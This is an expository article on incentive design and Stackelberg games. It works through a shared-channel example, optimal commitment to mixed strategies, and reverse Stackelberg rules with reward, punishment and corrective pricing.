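# Incentive design by a principal who commits first

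## A planner, self-interested agents and a rule announced in advance

Incentive design is the branch of game theory and economics that studies how one party can steer others by announcing in advance what it will pay or charge them for their actions. The party that sets the rule is the planner, which economists usually call the principal. The others are the agents. Each agent is free to choose its own actions and does what is best for itself once it knows the rule. A city that sets road tolls is a planner, and so is a utility that sets electricity prices. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) adds the example of a data buyer, who cannot tell data owners what to contribute but can change what they earn by contributing.

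### The order of events

The planner first announces a rule and commits to it. The agents see the rule and choose their actions. The planner then observes what it can of those actions and pays or collects what the rule prescribes.

The planner announces an incentive rule that sets a payment or penalty for each agent for everything the planner might observe. A tolling authority, for example, publishes a schedule of charges in January and collects a toll from a driver in June, after the driver has chosen a road. *Information Structure, Stackelberg Games, and Incentive Controllability* (Ho, Luh and Muralidharan, 1981) describes this order of play more generally, calling the planner the leader and the agent the follower. The leader is the player who announces a strategy first, though it may act second.

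Commitment here means that the planner's choice is binding and that the agents observe it before they act. If the planner could rewrite the schedule in June, drivers in January would respond to the charges they expected rather than the ones they had read. Even a binding schedule cannot influence anyone's route if nobody has seen it.

Several groups of researchers developed this setting largely independently. In 1934 the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg published a book that covered, among other topics, markets with two sellers in which one firm can act before the other. It was not available in English until *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2010). *Reverse Stackelberg Games, Part I* (Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn, 2012) recounts how control engineers took up the model in the 1970s to manage large systems with layers of decision makers, and then let the leader announce a function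 of the follower's choice instead of a single action. Leonid Hurwicz came to the subject from the debate over whether socialist planning could do as well as markets. In 1960 he defined a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a fixed rule turns the messages into an outcome. In a 1972 paper he asked why anyone would send honest messages, and *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007) calls that paper the pivotal moment. In the Soviet Union, Vladimir Burkov began the theory of active systems, which studies organisations whose members have their own aims, in 1969, and Yuri Germeier published a theorem in 1971 on games in which the first player's strategy is a function of the second player's choice. Novikov, a leading figure in Burkov's school, reports in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) that the school and the Western mechanism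 designers did not cite each other in the early years, although their formal foundation was the same.

### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

An agent's payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for that agent. Agent i's payoff before any money changes hands is u_i, and the rule pays the agent t_i, which is negative if the agent is charged. Both can depend on what everyone does. The agent tries to maximize u_i + t_i. Vasileiou and colleagues use costs instead of payoffs, which reverses the signs, and note that adding the incentive to the agent's own preference is standard in contract theory.

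A best response is an action that gives an agent its highest payoff, given the rule and what the others do. When every agent is playing a best response to the rest, their choices form a Nash equilibrium. In symbols, if b stands for the actions of the others, agent i's action x_i must satisfy

u_i(x_i, b) + t_i(x_i, b) ≥ u_i(x_i′, b) + t_i(x_i′, b)

for every alternative x_i′ open to it. The condition only covers changes that one agent makes alone. Two agents in a Nash equilibrium may both prefer some other outcome that they could reach by moving together.

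A weaker notion allows for a mediator. Suppose that a mediator draws a combination of actions from a probability distribution that everyone knows, and tells each agent its own part and nothing else. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if every agent wants to follow its recommendation, given what that recommendation implies about the others. A traffic light works like this: a driver who sees green infers that the cross traffic sees red, and is happy to go. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, give the exact condition. If μ(a, b) is the probability that the mediator recommends a to agent i and b to the others, then for every a and every alternative a′

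Σ_b μ(a, b) u_i(a, b) ≥ Σ_b μ(a, b) u_i(a′, b),

where u_i now includes any payment. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, one in which an agent's recommendation carries no news about the others. The converse fails, so a planner who wants to be sure of what agents will do has more outcomes to worry about once they can coordinate through a mediator.

An externality is the effect of one agent's action on the other agents' payoffs. Collective welfare, in the simplest version, is the sum of all payoffs before payments. Payments cancel out because the planner receives whatever an agent pays. Vasileiou and colleagues allow a more general aim, in which the planner cares about the size of the payments as well as the actions.

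### Two users of a shared channel

Felegyhazi and Hubaux (2006), in *Game Theory in Wireless Networks*, explain why radio is a natural source of examples: devices usually share a channel, so the way one of them behaves affects how well its neighbours can communicate. Take two users of such a channel. Each chooses a load, meaning how much traffic to send, anywhere between 0 and 15 units. User i, sharing with user j, gets

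u_i = 15x_i − x_i² − ½x_i·x_j.

The first term is the value of the traffic. The second is the user's own cost, which rises faster and faster as its load grows. The third is interference, the only term that involves the other user.

Start with no planner and no payments. If user j's load stays fixed, a small increase in user i's load changes user i's payoff at the rate 15 − 2x_i − ½x_j. User i gains by sending more as long as this rate is positive, and stops when it reaches zero, so its best response is

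x_i = 7.5 − ¼x_j.

A user alone on the channel would send 7.5. With both present, each responds to the other, and the only pair of loads that solves both equations is 6 and 6. Each user then gets 90 − 36 − 18 = 36, for a total of 72.

Now add the two payoffs and look for the loads that make the sum largest. The sum is

W = 15(x_1 + x_2) − x_1² − x_2² − x_1·x_2,

and a small increase in user i's load changes it at the rate 15 − 2x_i − x_j. Setting this to zero for both users gives loads of 5 and 5. Each user gets 75 − 25 − 12.5 = 37.5, for a total of 75.

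Both users would be better off at a load of 5, but neither would stay there. If one user stays at 5, the other's best response is 6.25, which raises the deviating user's payoff from 37.5 to about 39.1 and lowers the first user's to about 34.4.

The two rates of change differ by ½x_j, the amount by which an extra unit of user i's load lowers user j's payoff. User i ignores this harm because it falls on user j, and so welfare at the equilibrium is 3 units below the optimum. If user 1 alone cut its load from the equilibrium level of 6 to 5, its own payoff would fall from 36 to 35 and user 2's would rise from 36 to 39. The pair would gain 2, but user 1 would lose 1, so it does not make the cut. A charge of 2.5 per unit of load, equal to the harm that a unit does at the optimum, would make each user take account of that harm and bring both loads down to 5. *An Optimization and Control Theoretic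 Approach to Noncooperative Game Design* (Alpcan, Pavel and Stefanovic, 2010) uses prices for the same purpose in models of network congestion and wireless power control.

The loss in this example is small, 4 per cent of the best total, but that depends on the numbers chosen. If the interference coefficient were 1 instead of ½, the equilibrium total would be 50 and the best total 56.25, a loss of about 11 per cent. Roughgarden and Tardos, in *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria*, start from the familiar fact that self-interested play can end worse than a centrally designed outcome, and study how large the difference can be.

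Could a mediator help the users without any payments? In this game it could not, and the reason is instructive. Consider the function

P = 15(x_1 + x_2) − x_1² − x_2² − ½x_1·x_2.

Whenever one user changes its load, P changes by exactly as much as that user's payoff. Game theorists call such a function a potential. Neyman (1997), in *Correlated Equilibrium and Potential Games*, proved that a game has only one correlated equilibrium if it has a smooth, strictly concave potential (one that curves downward in every direction) and each player chooses from a closed, bounded, convex set, such as the loads from 0 to 15. The channel meets these conditions, so loads of 6 and 6 are its only correlated equilibrium as well as its only Nash equilibrium. *Improving Nash by coarse correlation* (2014) shows that in a class of symmetric two-person games with quadratic payoffs, the potentials are concave,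 so no correlated equilibrium improves on the Nash payoffs. The externality is also visible in the potential. Users who each maximize their own payoff end up at the loads that maximize P, but P counts the interference term only once, while welfare counts it twice because both users suffer from it.

### A planner who wants welfare and one who wants profit

The planner may want the highest collective welfare or money for itself, and the same theory covers both cases. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences published *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007) for the general public when Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson shared the economics prize. It warns that people with the power to choose an institution won't necessarily choose an efficient one, and that their choice is likely to reflect their own interests.

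In the channel example, the two aims lead to very different prices. Suppose a company owns the channel, charges a price p for each unit of load and keeps the proceeds. Each user's equilibrium load falls to 6 − 0.4p, so the company takes in 2p(6 − 0.4p). Its revenue is largest at a price of 7.5, where each user sends 3 units and the company earns 45. Payoffs before payments then total 63, less than the 72 the users reached with no planner, because a price three times the corrective one drives out traffic that was worth sending.

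This result depends on the company being able to charge only a price per unit. If it can also charge a fixed fee for access, it does better by setting the price at 2.5, which holds both loads at 5 and leaves each user with 25, and then charging each user a fee of just under 25. The channel is then used as well as it can be, and the company keeps nearly all of the 75. Whether a profit-seeking planner wastes any of the possible gains therefore depends on the instruments it has, and the size of the gains is a separate matter from how they are divided.

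### Five premises of the ideal case

In the model of Vasileiou and colleagues, a planner who knows the agents' costs can always design payments that make the socially best actions an equilibrium, as in the channel example. But the calculation is easy only because of five assumptions: the planner knows the payoffs, it sees the actions, the agents play the equilibrium the planner intended, they respond sincerely, and they believe the planner's promise.

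The corrective price of 2.5 came from the numbers 15, 1 and ½. An actual operator would seldom know what traffic is worth to each user, and it may not learn much by asking. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the example of people who understate how much they will benefit from a joint project to contribute less to its cost. Economists call an agent's private information about its preferences or costs its type, and they call the resulting difficulty adverse selection.

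To charge a price per unit of load, the planner must also be able to measure the load. Where the planner cannot observe an action, such as how hard an employee works, it can pay only for results, which may also depend on luck. This problem is called hidden action, or moral hazard. Myerson connects it to adverse selection by imagining a trustworthy mediator who collects everyone's private information and then recommends an action to each person. The plan works only if people find it in their interest to report honestly and obey the recommendations.

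Even with full information, a planner may have a rule with several equilibria, only some of which it likes. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both submit bids, tend to have many equilibria, some with very little trade. Novikov describes two ways of judging such a rule. The planner can look at the equilibrium that is best for it, assuming that indifferent agents will choose what the planner prefers, an assumption the Soviet school called the benevolence hypothesis. Or it can look at the worst equilibrium and count only on what the rule guarantees. Both ways give the same result in the channel, because a price per unit adds only a linear term to the potential and so leaves the equilibrium unique.

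A planner who does not know the agents' payoffs can try to infer them by varying the price and watching how the agents respond, the approach Vasileiou and colleagues take. The inference is sound if each response is the agents' equilibrium play under the current price. But an agent who realises that today's load will affect tomorrow's price has a reason to choose its load to influence that price, and if it does, the planner will infer the wrong payoffs.

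Finally, the agents have to believe that the planner will do what it announced. Ho and colleagues consider the crudest rule, in which the leader threatens to punish the follower severely for anything other than the desired action. In theory, this works whenever the leader can hurt the follower enough. But carrying out the punishment may hurt the leader too, and a follower who notices this may doubt the threat.

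## What a leader gains by committing to a strategy

The planner in the channel example charged money and also committed in advance. Commitment can be valuable even when no money changes hands. To measure that value separately, we can make the planner one of the players, a leader who commits to an action before a follower responds.

### A game with two actions each

*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) works through a game in which the leader chooses the row and the follower chooses the column. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

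| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| D | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the leader and follower choose at the same time, the leader plays U, which gives it 1 more than D in either column. The follower can work this out, so it plays L, and each gets 1. This is the only Nash equilibrium. The leader would much prefer the right-hand column, but the follower will go there only if it thinks D is at least as likely as U.

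If the leader visibly commits to D, the follower gets 0 from L and 1 from R, so it plays R and the leader gets 2. This is twice the leader's payoff without commitment, even though D is worse for the leader than its other action whatever the follower does.

Announcing D without being bound to it would not change the follower's choice. The leader would still earn 1 more by playing U, whatever the follower does. The follower knows this, so it plays L.

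The leader can do better than 2 by committing to a mixed strategy, which means drawing its action at random with probabilities it has fixed in advance. Let p be the probability of U. The follower then expects p from L and 1 − p from R, so R is a best response as long as p is no more than ½. While the follower plays R, the leader expects

3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p.

The best choice is therefore p = ½, which gives the leader 2.5. This is its Stackelberg payoff, the most it can get by committing once against a follower who responds optimally. At exactly ½ the follower is indifferent, so the leader gets 2.5 if the follower chooses R but only 0.5 if it chooses L. To avoid depending on that choice, the leader can play U with probability 0.49. The follower then strictly prefers R, and the leader gets 2.49.

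Committing to a mixture is different from tossing a coin to decide which action to commit to. If the leader tosses the coin first and then commits to U or D, the follower responds to the action it sees. The leader gets 1 from U and 2 from D, so a fair coin gives it 1.5 on average, and no lottery over the two commitments can give it more than the 2 it gets by committing to D. The mixture is worth more because the follower has to move before it knows which action was drawn.

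*Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) describes committing to a randomized strategy as realistic when followers can observe how often the leader takes each action over a long period, but not which action it is taking this time. Security patrols are the best-known case. *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* (Conitzer and Korzhyk, 2011) cites the random placement of checkpoints and dog teams at Los Angeles International Airport and the assignment of air marshals to flights. An attacker may learn how often guards visit a terminal without learning whether they will be there today, though a real attacker's estimate of the frequency would be rougher than the model assumes.

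### Why the right mixture never hurts

The gain in Conitzer's game is an example of a general result. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved that a leader facing one follower earns at least its Nash and correlated equilibrium payoffs in the simultaneous game.

A leader who commits to a mixed strategy can do at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium. If the leader commits to the mixture it plays in the equilibrium, the follower faces the same mixture as before, so every action it might have used there is still a best response. The leader's equilibrium payoff is an average over those actions, so at least one of them gives the leader at least that much. A follower who breaks ties in the leader's favour will choose that action or one that is at least as good for the leader.

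A leader that commits to a mixed strategy can do at least as well as in any correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions and tells each player only its own part. A follower told to play b can infer the probability of each of the leader's actions, and b is a best response to that mixture. Each recommendation has its own mixture, and the leader's payoff is an average over the recommendations. The leader can therefore commit to the mixture for the recommendation after which it does best. The follower plays the action recommended there, and the leader gets at least its old average. The correlated equilibrium also required the leader to be willing to obey the mediator, but a committed leader doesn't need to meet that condition. Conitzer and Korzhyk derive the result from this difference.

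Both arguments assume that an indifferent follower does what the leader likes. Without that assumption, the leader's payoff may fall anywhere in an interval, but von Stengel and Zamir showed in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004) that this interval is still at least as good for the leader as the set of equilibrium payoffs. The interval is a single number in generic games, and a game with randomly drawn payoffs is generic with probability one. One non-generic example is a game in which the follower gets the same payoff whatever anyone does, because the leader cannot make the follower prefer one action by adjusting its strategy.

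In almost all games the leader can get as close as it likes to its Stackelberg payoff, but it may not be able to guarantee exactly that payoff. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proved that in almost all games the best commitment is either a single action to which the follower has only one best response, or a mixture to which the follower has more than one, at least one of them worse for the leader. In Conitzer's game the best commitment is a mixture, and the follower's other best response would reduce the leader's payoff from 2.5 to 0.5.

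The leader can give the follower a stronger reason not to play L by lowering p below 0.5, but this reduces the leader's own payoff. With p = 0.49, the leader gives up only 0.01, but the follower would lose only 0.02 by playing L, so a slightly careless follower might do so. With p = 0.4, the leader gets 2.4 and the follower would lose 0.2. How far to lower p depends on how precisely the leader expects the follower to optimize, which can't be determined from the payoffs in the table.

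The theorem also requires that the leader be free to choose any mixture of actions. In matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin, and the leader wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each side half the time, and the leader's expected payoff is 0. Sauerberg and Oesterheld use the game to show how being forced to commit to a single action can hurt the leader. The follower sees the leader's side and shows the opposite one, so the leader gets −1. Promising payments would not help, since they would come out of the leader's own payoff. If the leader can commit to the even mixture instead, its expected payoff is still 0.

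Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. In such games, a leader who commits to the best mixture gets exactly its equilibrium payoff, which Conitzer explains is what von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem amounts to. *The (No) Value of Commitment* (Hancart, 2025) shows that the principal in a principal-agent problem also gains nothing from committing if the agent has finitely many strategies and the principal's value function is continuous in the mechanism. Conitzer's game lacks this continuity, because the follower switches columns as p rises past ½ and the leader's payoff drops from 2.5 to about 0.5.

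### Computing the best commitment

A leader with many actions has infinitely many mixtures to choose from. Even if it tried only mixtures with whole-percentage probabilities, ten actions would give it more than four trillion to check. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a much faster method in 2006, which works because the follower has finitely many actions and needs only one of them as its reply.

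The leader takes the follower's actions one at a time. For each action b it looks for the best mixture to which b is a best response. If p_a is the probability of the leader's action a, and u_1 and u_2 are the payoffs of leader and follower, the problem is to

maximize Σ_a p_a u_1(a, b)

subject to Σ_a p_a u_2(a, b) ≥ Σ_a p_a u_2(a, b′) for every alternative b′,

where the probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1. The objective and the constraints are all linear in the probabilities, so this is a linear program, a kind of problem that computers can solve in polynomial time (the time needed grows only as a power of the problem's size). Some actions may have no solution because they are never a best response. Among the others, the leader picks the program with the highest value.

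Conitzer's game needs two such programs. To induce L, the leader maximizes p subject to p ≥ 1 − p. The solution is p = 1, with a value of 1, the same as without commitment. To induce R, it maximizes 2 + p subject to 1 − p ≥ p, which gives p = ½ and a value of 2.5.

The best commitment is easier to compute than the outcome of simultaneous play. Finding even one Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, and Conitzer remarks that computer scientists generally give up on finding an efficient algorithm once they have a result of this kind. In a Nash equilibrium each player's mixture must be a best response to the other's, so neither can be fixed first, whereas a committed leader has no such condition to meet. The leader must still know u_2 or learn it from the follower's responses.

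Conitzer and Korzhyk merged the separate programs into one, with a probability for every pair of actions (a, b). The leader draws a pair from this distribution, recommends b to the follower and plays a itself. The constraints are those of a correlated equilibrium, without the ones that keep the leader from deviating. With one follower, the leader loses nothing by always recommending the same action, so the solution is an ordinary mixed strategy. In tests on games with 50 actions for each player, the single program was usually faster.

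### Several followers

Von Stengel and Zamir found that most of their conclusions no longer hold when there are two or more followers. Once the leader commits, the followers face a game among themselves, and the leader's payoff depends on how they play it.

Suppose a leader must choose between two commitments, after which two followers each choose X or Y. Under the first commitment, if both followers choose X, each follower gets 1 and the leader gets 10. If both choose Y, each follower gets 2 and the leader gets 0. If their choices differ, nobody gets anything. Under the second commitment, each follower has one action that is best for it whatever the other does, and the leader gets 4. The leader may not get 10 from the first commitment, because although both followers choosing X is a Nash equilibrium, they would both be better off choosing Y.

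A single indifferent follower loses nothing by choosing what the leader prefers, and the leader can usually break the tie with a tiny adjustment. In this example, the followers are not indifferent, since each gets 1 less in the equilibrium the leader wants, and both equilibria would survive a small change in the followers' payoffs. The leader's payoff from the first commitment is undefined until we specify which equilibrium the followers will play. *Induced Stackelberg Equilibrium Seeking via Iterative Tikhonov Regularization* (2026) shows the same ambiguity in a game with one leader and two followers, where standard algorithms that improve the leader's choice step by step may fail unless they include a rule for selecting an equilibrium.

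Most of the literature lets the leader assume that followers will play its favourite equilibrium. Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*, warn that this assumption can end in disaster, and study a leader who judges each commitment by the equilibrium that is worst for it. In the example, this leader takes the safe 4. Li, Zhang and Zhu also allow for followers who are slightly out of equilibrium, because a small change in the leader's choice can abruptly change the set of exact equilibria, so a commitment very close to the best one could have a very different value.

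If the followers play the leader's favourite equilibrium, the Nash half of the theorem still holds. The leader can commit to its mixture from any Nash equilibrium, and the other players' strategies in that equilibrium are still an equilibrium among them. The correlated half fails because a leader who only commits to a mixture cannot coordinate the followers with one another, as a mediator can.

The leader can recover that ability by sending signals of its own. Conitzer and Korzhyk give the example of a wildlife refuge with two open areas, A and B. The manager goes to one of them. The lion goes to A, B or a hiding place, and gets 0 if it meets a human and 1 otherwise. The photographer goes to A or B or stays at home, and gets 2 for finding the lion, 1 for staying at home and 0 for going out without finding it. The manager gets 2 if the lion is in the same area, 1 if it is in the other open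 area and 0 if it hides.

Without signals, a manager who mixes between A and B makes both areas risky, so the lion hides. If the manager commits to A, the lion can safely visit B as long as the photographer stays at home. The photographer will stay at home only if the lion is at B no more than half of the time, so the manager's expected payoff is at most ½. With signals, the manager tosses a coin to choose its own area, privately tells the lion to go to the other one and tells the photographer to stay at home. The photographer doesn't know which area the lion is in, so a trip is worth no more than staying at home. The lion is always in the open and never meets anyone, and the manager gets 1 every time. The manager still has to commit, because after sending the lion to B it would prefer to go there too.

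*Commitments with Ambiguity* (Collina, Derr and Roth, 2024) finds that when there are several followers, an ambiguous commitment can be strictly better for the leader than a precise one.

### Adding payments

Sauerberg and Oesterheld let the leader promise payments as well, which depend on the outcome and can never be negative. The two instruments can achieve together what neither achieves alone, as in this game, where the leader's payoff again comes first:

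| | Leader plays Top | Leader plays Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Follower plays Left | −1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Follower plays Middle | −1, −2 | 0, 2 |
| Follower plays Right | −1, 0 | 0, 1 |

The leader can profit only if the outcome is Bottom and Left. In the only Nash equilibrium, the follower plays Middle and the leader gets 0. The leader can do better by committing to play Top one third of the time and to pay the follower 1 whenever the outcome is Bottom and Left. The follower then expects ⅔ from each of its three actions. If it breaks the tie in the leader's favour, it plays Left, and the leader gets ⅓ after the payment. Playing Top some of the time makes Middle less attractive to the follower, and the payment offsets Right's advantage. The leader cannot get more than 0 with payments alone or a committed mixture alone.

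With one follower, the problem remains easy when payments are added, because the leader still solves one linear program per follower action. With two or more followers who play the leader's favourite Nash equilibrium, Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that finding the best commitment is NP-hard, even if the leader has only one action and so chooses only the payments. A fast method for this problem would give fast methods for a huge range of other problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

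The proof builds a hard problem about networks into the followers' game. Given two groups of points, with links between some points in one group and some in the other, the problem is to decide whether there are k points in each group such that each of the k in one group is linked to all k in the other. In the game, each of two followers picks a point from its own group. They benefit from picking linked points, but a follower who picks any point with probability above 1/k lets the other exploit this. An equilibrium that is good for the leader exists exactly when the problem has a solution, and payments do not change this.

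If the leader can send correlated signals, one linear program finds the best commitment in polynomial time for any number of followers. The leader draws a combination of actions, tells each follower which action to take, and pays the follower for complying. The problem is linear because the leader chooses the probability of each combination directly. In a Nash equilibrium, the followers randomize independently, so the probability of a combination is a product of separate probabilities and the problem is no longer linear.

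Even with signals, the problem is hard under standard assumptions about computation if a single follower has private information about its payoffs. The problem then includes setting the most profitable prices for a buyer whose tastes the seller does not know.

### The leader's gain and the total

The theorem does not rule out a loss for the follower. When the leader in Conitzer's game commits to D, the total payoff rises from 2 to 3, and the leader gets the entire increase. When the leader commits to the even mixture, the total is also 3, but the follower gets only 0.5, half of what it gets without commitment. The follower can also gain from the leader's commitment. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* (2024) gives an example in a contest where two players divide their budgets among several battlefields.

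The total payoff can also fall. In the channel example, two users who chose their loads at the same time sent 6 each and got 36 each. If user 1 commits to its load first, user 2's best response is still 7.5 − ¼x_1, so every extra unit user 1 sends makes user 2 send a quarter of a unit less. Substituting this into user 1's payoff gives 11.25x_1 − 0.875x_1², which is largest at a load of about 6.43. User 1 then gets about 36.2 and user 2 about 34.7. The leader gains less than 0.2, the follower loses almost 1.3, and the total falls from 72 to about 70.9.

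Conitzer mentions research on benevolent leaders, such as the owner of a system who controls part of its activity and wants the whole to work well. If user 1 were such a leader, it would commit to a load of about 4.6. User 2 would respond with about 6.3, and the total would be about 73.6, roughly halfway from the equilibrium to the optimum of 75. User 1 cannot close the rest of the gap by fixing its own load, because user 2 would respond to a load of 5 by sending more than 5.

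## Committing to a rule that responds to what agents do

A benevolent user 1 can bring the channel to its optimum by announcing a load that depends on what user 2 does, but not by committing to a fixed load. It could promise to send 5 units if user 2 sends 5, and 15 otherwise. User 2 would then send 5, because it would get 37.5 by doing so and at most about 14.1 by sending anything else.

### From an action to a function

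In a reverse, or inverse, Stackelberg game, the leader announces a function that determines its action from the follower's. The leader must see what the follower did before taking its own action. Groot and colleagues point out that the ordinary Stackelberg game is the special case in which the function is constant. A leader who can announce any function can therefore do at least as well as one who can only announce an action.

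Their example has a leader who chooses y and a follower who chooses x, each trying to keep its own cost low:

leader's cost = (x − 5)² + y²

follower's cost = y² + x² − xy.

The leader would like x = 5 and y = 0, which would cost it nothing. If it announces y = 0, the follower chooses x = 0. The best single number it can announce is y = 2, to which the follower responds with x = 1, and the leader's cost is 20. If it instead announces the rule y = 2x − 10, the follower's cost becomes 3x² − 30x + 100, which is smallest at x = 5. The follower therefore chooses x = 5, the rule sets y to 0, and the leader's cost is zero.

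The slope of 2 comes from the follower's costs. At the target, raising x increases the follower's cost at a rate of 10, and raising y reduces it at a rate of 5. If y rises by 2 for every unit of x, the two effects cancel, so the follower gains nothing from a small move. The follower's cost is also strictly convex (it curves upward in every direction), so a large move doesn't help either. Zheng and Basar (1982) generalized this method in *Existence and derivation of optimal affine incentive schemes for Stackelberg games*. They proved that an affine rule (a constant plus a fixed multiple of the follower's action) can induce the leader's target if the follower's cost is smooth and strictly convex and the leader's decision affects that cost at the target.

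The rule benefits the leader but leaves the follower worse off, with a cost of 25 instead of the 3 it incurs when the leader announces y = 2. Contract theory normally includes a participation constraint, which lets an agent reject a bad offer. Groot and colleagues note that the usual formulations of the reverse Stackelberg game do not include one directly.

### Reward and punishment

Germeier's 1971 theorem gives the most that a leader can guarantee itself with a function, and Novikov sets it out in full. Let a be the leader's action, b the follower's, and g the most that the follower can be sure of getting if the leader does all it can to hurt it:

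g = max_b min_a u_2(a, b).

The leader looks for its favourite pair (a*, b*) among those that give the follower more than g, the payoff the follower can guarantee itself. It promises to play a* if the follower plays b*, and threatens to answer anything else with whatever hurts the follower most. The follower complies because it gets more than g by complying and at most g otherwise. As a fallback, the leader can punish every action except the safe ones, which secure g for the follower, and answer those with its own favourite reply. By the theorem, the leader gets the better of these two results, with the fallback valued at the safe action that is worst for the leader. *Inverse Stackelberg Solutions for Games with Many Followers*, a 2014 paper, also describes the one-follower solution in terms of the follower's guaranteed payoff.

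In Conitzer's game, the leader got 2.5 by committing to an even mixture of U and D. Now suppose the leader sees the follower's column before playing. The leader can hold the follower to 0 in either column, so g is 0. It announces in advance that it will play D if the follower chooses L, and that if the follower chooses R it will play U with probability 0.99 and D otherwise. The follower expects 0.01 from R and 0 from L, so it chooses R, and the leader expects 2.99. By raising that probability toward 1, the leader can get as close to 3 as it likes, but it cannot guarantee exactly 3, because the follower would then be indifferent between the columns.

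In the channel, a selfish user 1 could use the threat of sending 15 units to raise its own payoff. User 2 can guarantee itself a payoff of only about 14.1 against that threat, so user 1 can demand that user 2 send about 1.4 while user 1 sends 7. User 1 then gets about 51, far more than the 36.2 it can get by committing to a fixed load. The total payoff falls to about 65, less than the 72 the users reach without commitment. But if user 2 defied the demand by sending 3.75, user 1 would have to carry out the threat, which would leave it with a payoff of −28.

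Novikov reports that economists in the 1970s mentioned a similar rule, a contract that punishes any departure from the required action, but only in remarking on the easy case where the action is observable. The control engineers did not cite Germeier. Luh, Olsder and Ho gave the engineers' best-known statement in *A control-theoretic view on incentives* (1982). Vasileiou and colleagues credit Ho and his coauthors with the idea of treating an incentive as feedback, like the signal a controller uses to steer a machine.

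Ho and colleagues had set out the method in 1981. The leader first works out what it would choose if the follower cooperated fully. It then works out how the follower would respond to each possible rule, and looks for a rule that brings about the cooperative outcome. They applied this to a regulated electricity company that wants its customers to use exactly its full capacity. The company sets the price per unit equal to the customers' marginal benefit at full capacity, so that they choose to use that amount. It then adds a fixed charge so that its revenue covers the cost of generation plus the profit the regulator allows.

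Such a rule can also save the planner from repeatedly changing its price. Matt, Bolognani and Dörfler (2026), in *Optimal Functional Incentives for Control*, point out that a planner who steers with a price can respond to a disturbance only as fast as it updates that price. Agents adjust by themselves under a fixed rule that depends on the state of the system. For example, Switzerland's transmission grid operator pays power plants and distribution companies for helping to keep the voltage stable. The payment depends on the voltage, and the operator leaves the formula unchanged for long periods while the participants respond to grid conditions.

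### A price for any target

When the leader's decision is a payment, it always affects the follower, so Zheng and Basar's last condition holds automatically. Suppose that the planner knows every agent's payoff, sees every action and can charge or pay any amount. It chooses a target x*, with each agent's action strictly inside its allowed range, and charges agent i a price p_i per unit. After the charge, agent i's payoff at the target changes with its own action at the rate ∂u_i/∂x_i − p_i. The planner can make this rate zero by setting

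p_i = ∂u_i/∂x_i, evaluated at x*.

The rule charges each agent its marginal gain at the target, so the slope of the agent's payoff after the charge is zero there. If each agent's payoff is concave in its own action, so that every extra unit adds less than the one before, this point is a maximum. No agent then gains by changing only its own action, so the target is a Nash equilibrium.

The planner can induce bad targets as well as good ones, by setting each user's price per unit equal to that user's marginal gain at the target. In the channel, user i's marginal gain is 15 − 2x_i − ½x_j. When both loads are 5, this is 2.5. When both are 3, it is 7.5, the price that maximized the channel owner's profit. To make user 1 send 7 and user 2 send 2, the planner charges user 1 nothing and user 2 a price of 7.5. To make both send 7, it pays each of them 2.5 per unit. A target at the edge of the range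 is easier still, because the price doesn't have to be exact. Any price of 15 or more keeps both users silent.

Vasileiou and colleagues prove a stronger result, which also covers the amount of money that changes hands. Let m_i be the amount that the planner wants agent i to pay at the target, which may be zero or negative. The rule is

charge to agent i = m_i + p_i(x_i − x_i*).

Under their convexity condition, this rule makes the target the only Nash equilibrium. Among smooth rules that depend only on the agent's own action and are convex in it, none that reaches the same target with the same payment charges less at any action. This is because a smooth rule that makes the target an equilibrium must have slope p_i there and must charge m_i, and a convex curve never falls below its tangent.

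The convexity condition, diagonal strict convexity, concerns how each agent's marginal cost responds to everyone's actions. These responses form a matrix with a row for each agent and a column for each action. The condition requires positive weights, one for each row, that make the weighted matrix, averaged with its transpose, positive definite at every combination of actions. Roughly, an agent's marginal cost must respond more strongly to its own action than to the actions of others. In the channel, the matrix has 2 on the diagonal and ½ elsewhere, so equal weights are enough. If the interference coefficient were 3 instead of ½, no weights would work. A price that made equal loads an equilibrium would then also support two other equilibria, each with one user sending traffic and the other sending none.

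### Three rules for the channel

The planner can move both loads from 6 to 5 in several ways. A plain tax charges 2.5 for each unit. A shifted tax charges 2.5(x_i − 5), so it collects nothing from a user who sends 5 and pays a user who sends less. A fine charges a fixed amount for any load other than 5. If the other user sends 5, a user's best alternative is 6.25, which raises their payoff by 1.5625 before the fine, so any fine above that amount is enough. The table uses a fine of 1.6, and its last two rows assume that the other user sends 5.

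| | Plain tax | Shifted tax | Fine of 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each user keeps at a load of 5 | 25 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Planner collects when both send 5 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| A user's loss from sending 5.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.36 |
| A user's loss from sending 6.25 | 1.56 | 1.56 | 0.04 |

**Participation.** With no planner, each user gets 36. The plain tax leaves each with 25, so both would vote against it, even though it raises the total from 72 to 75. They might still use the channel, since they would get nothing by staying off it. Under the shifted tax or the fine, each user gets 1.5 more than with no planner, so neither has a reason to object.

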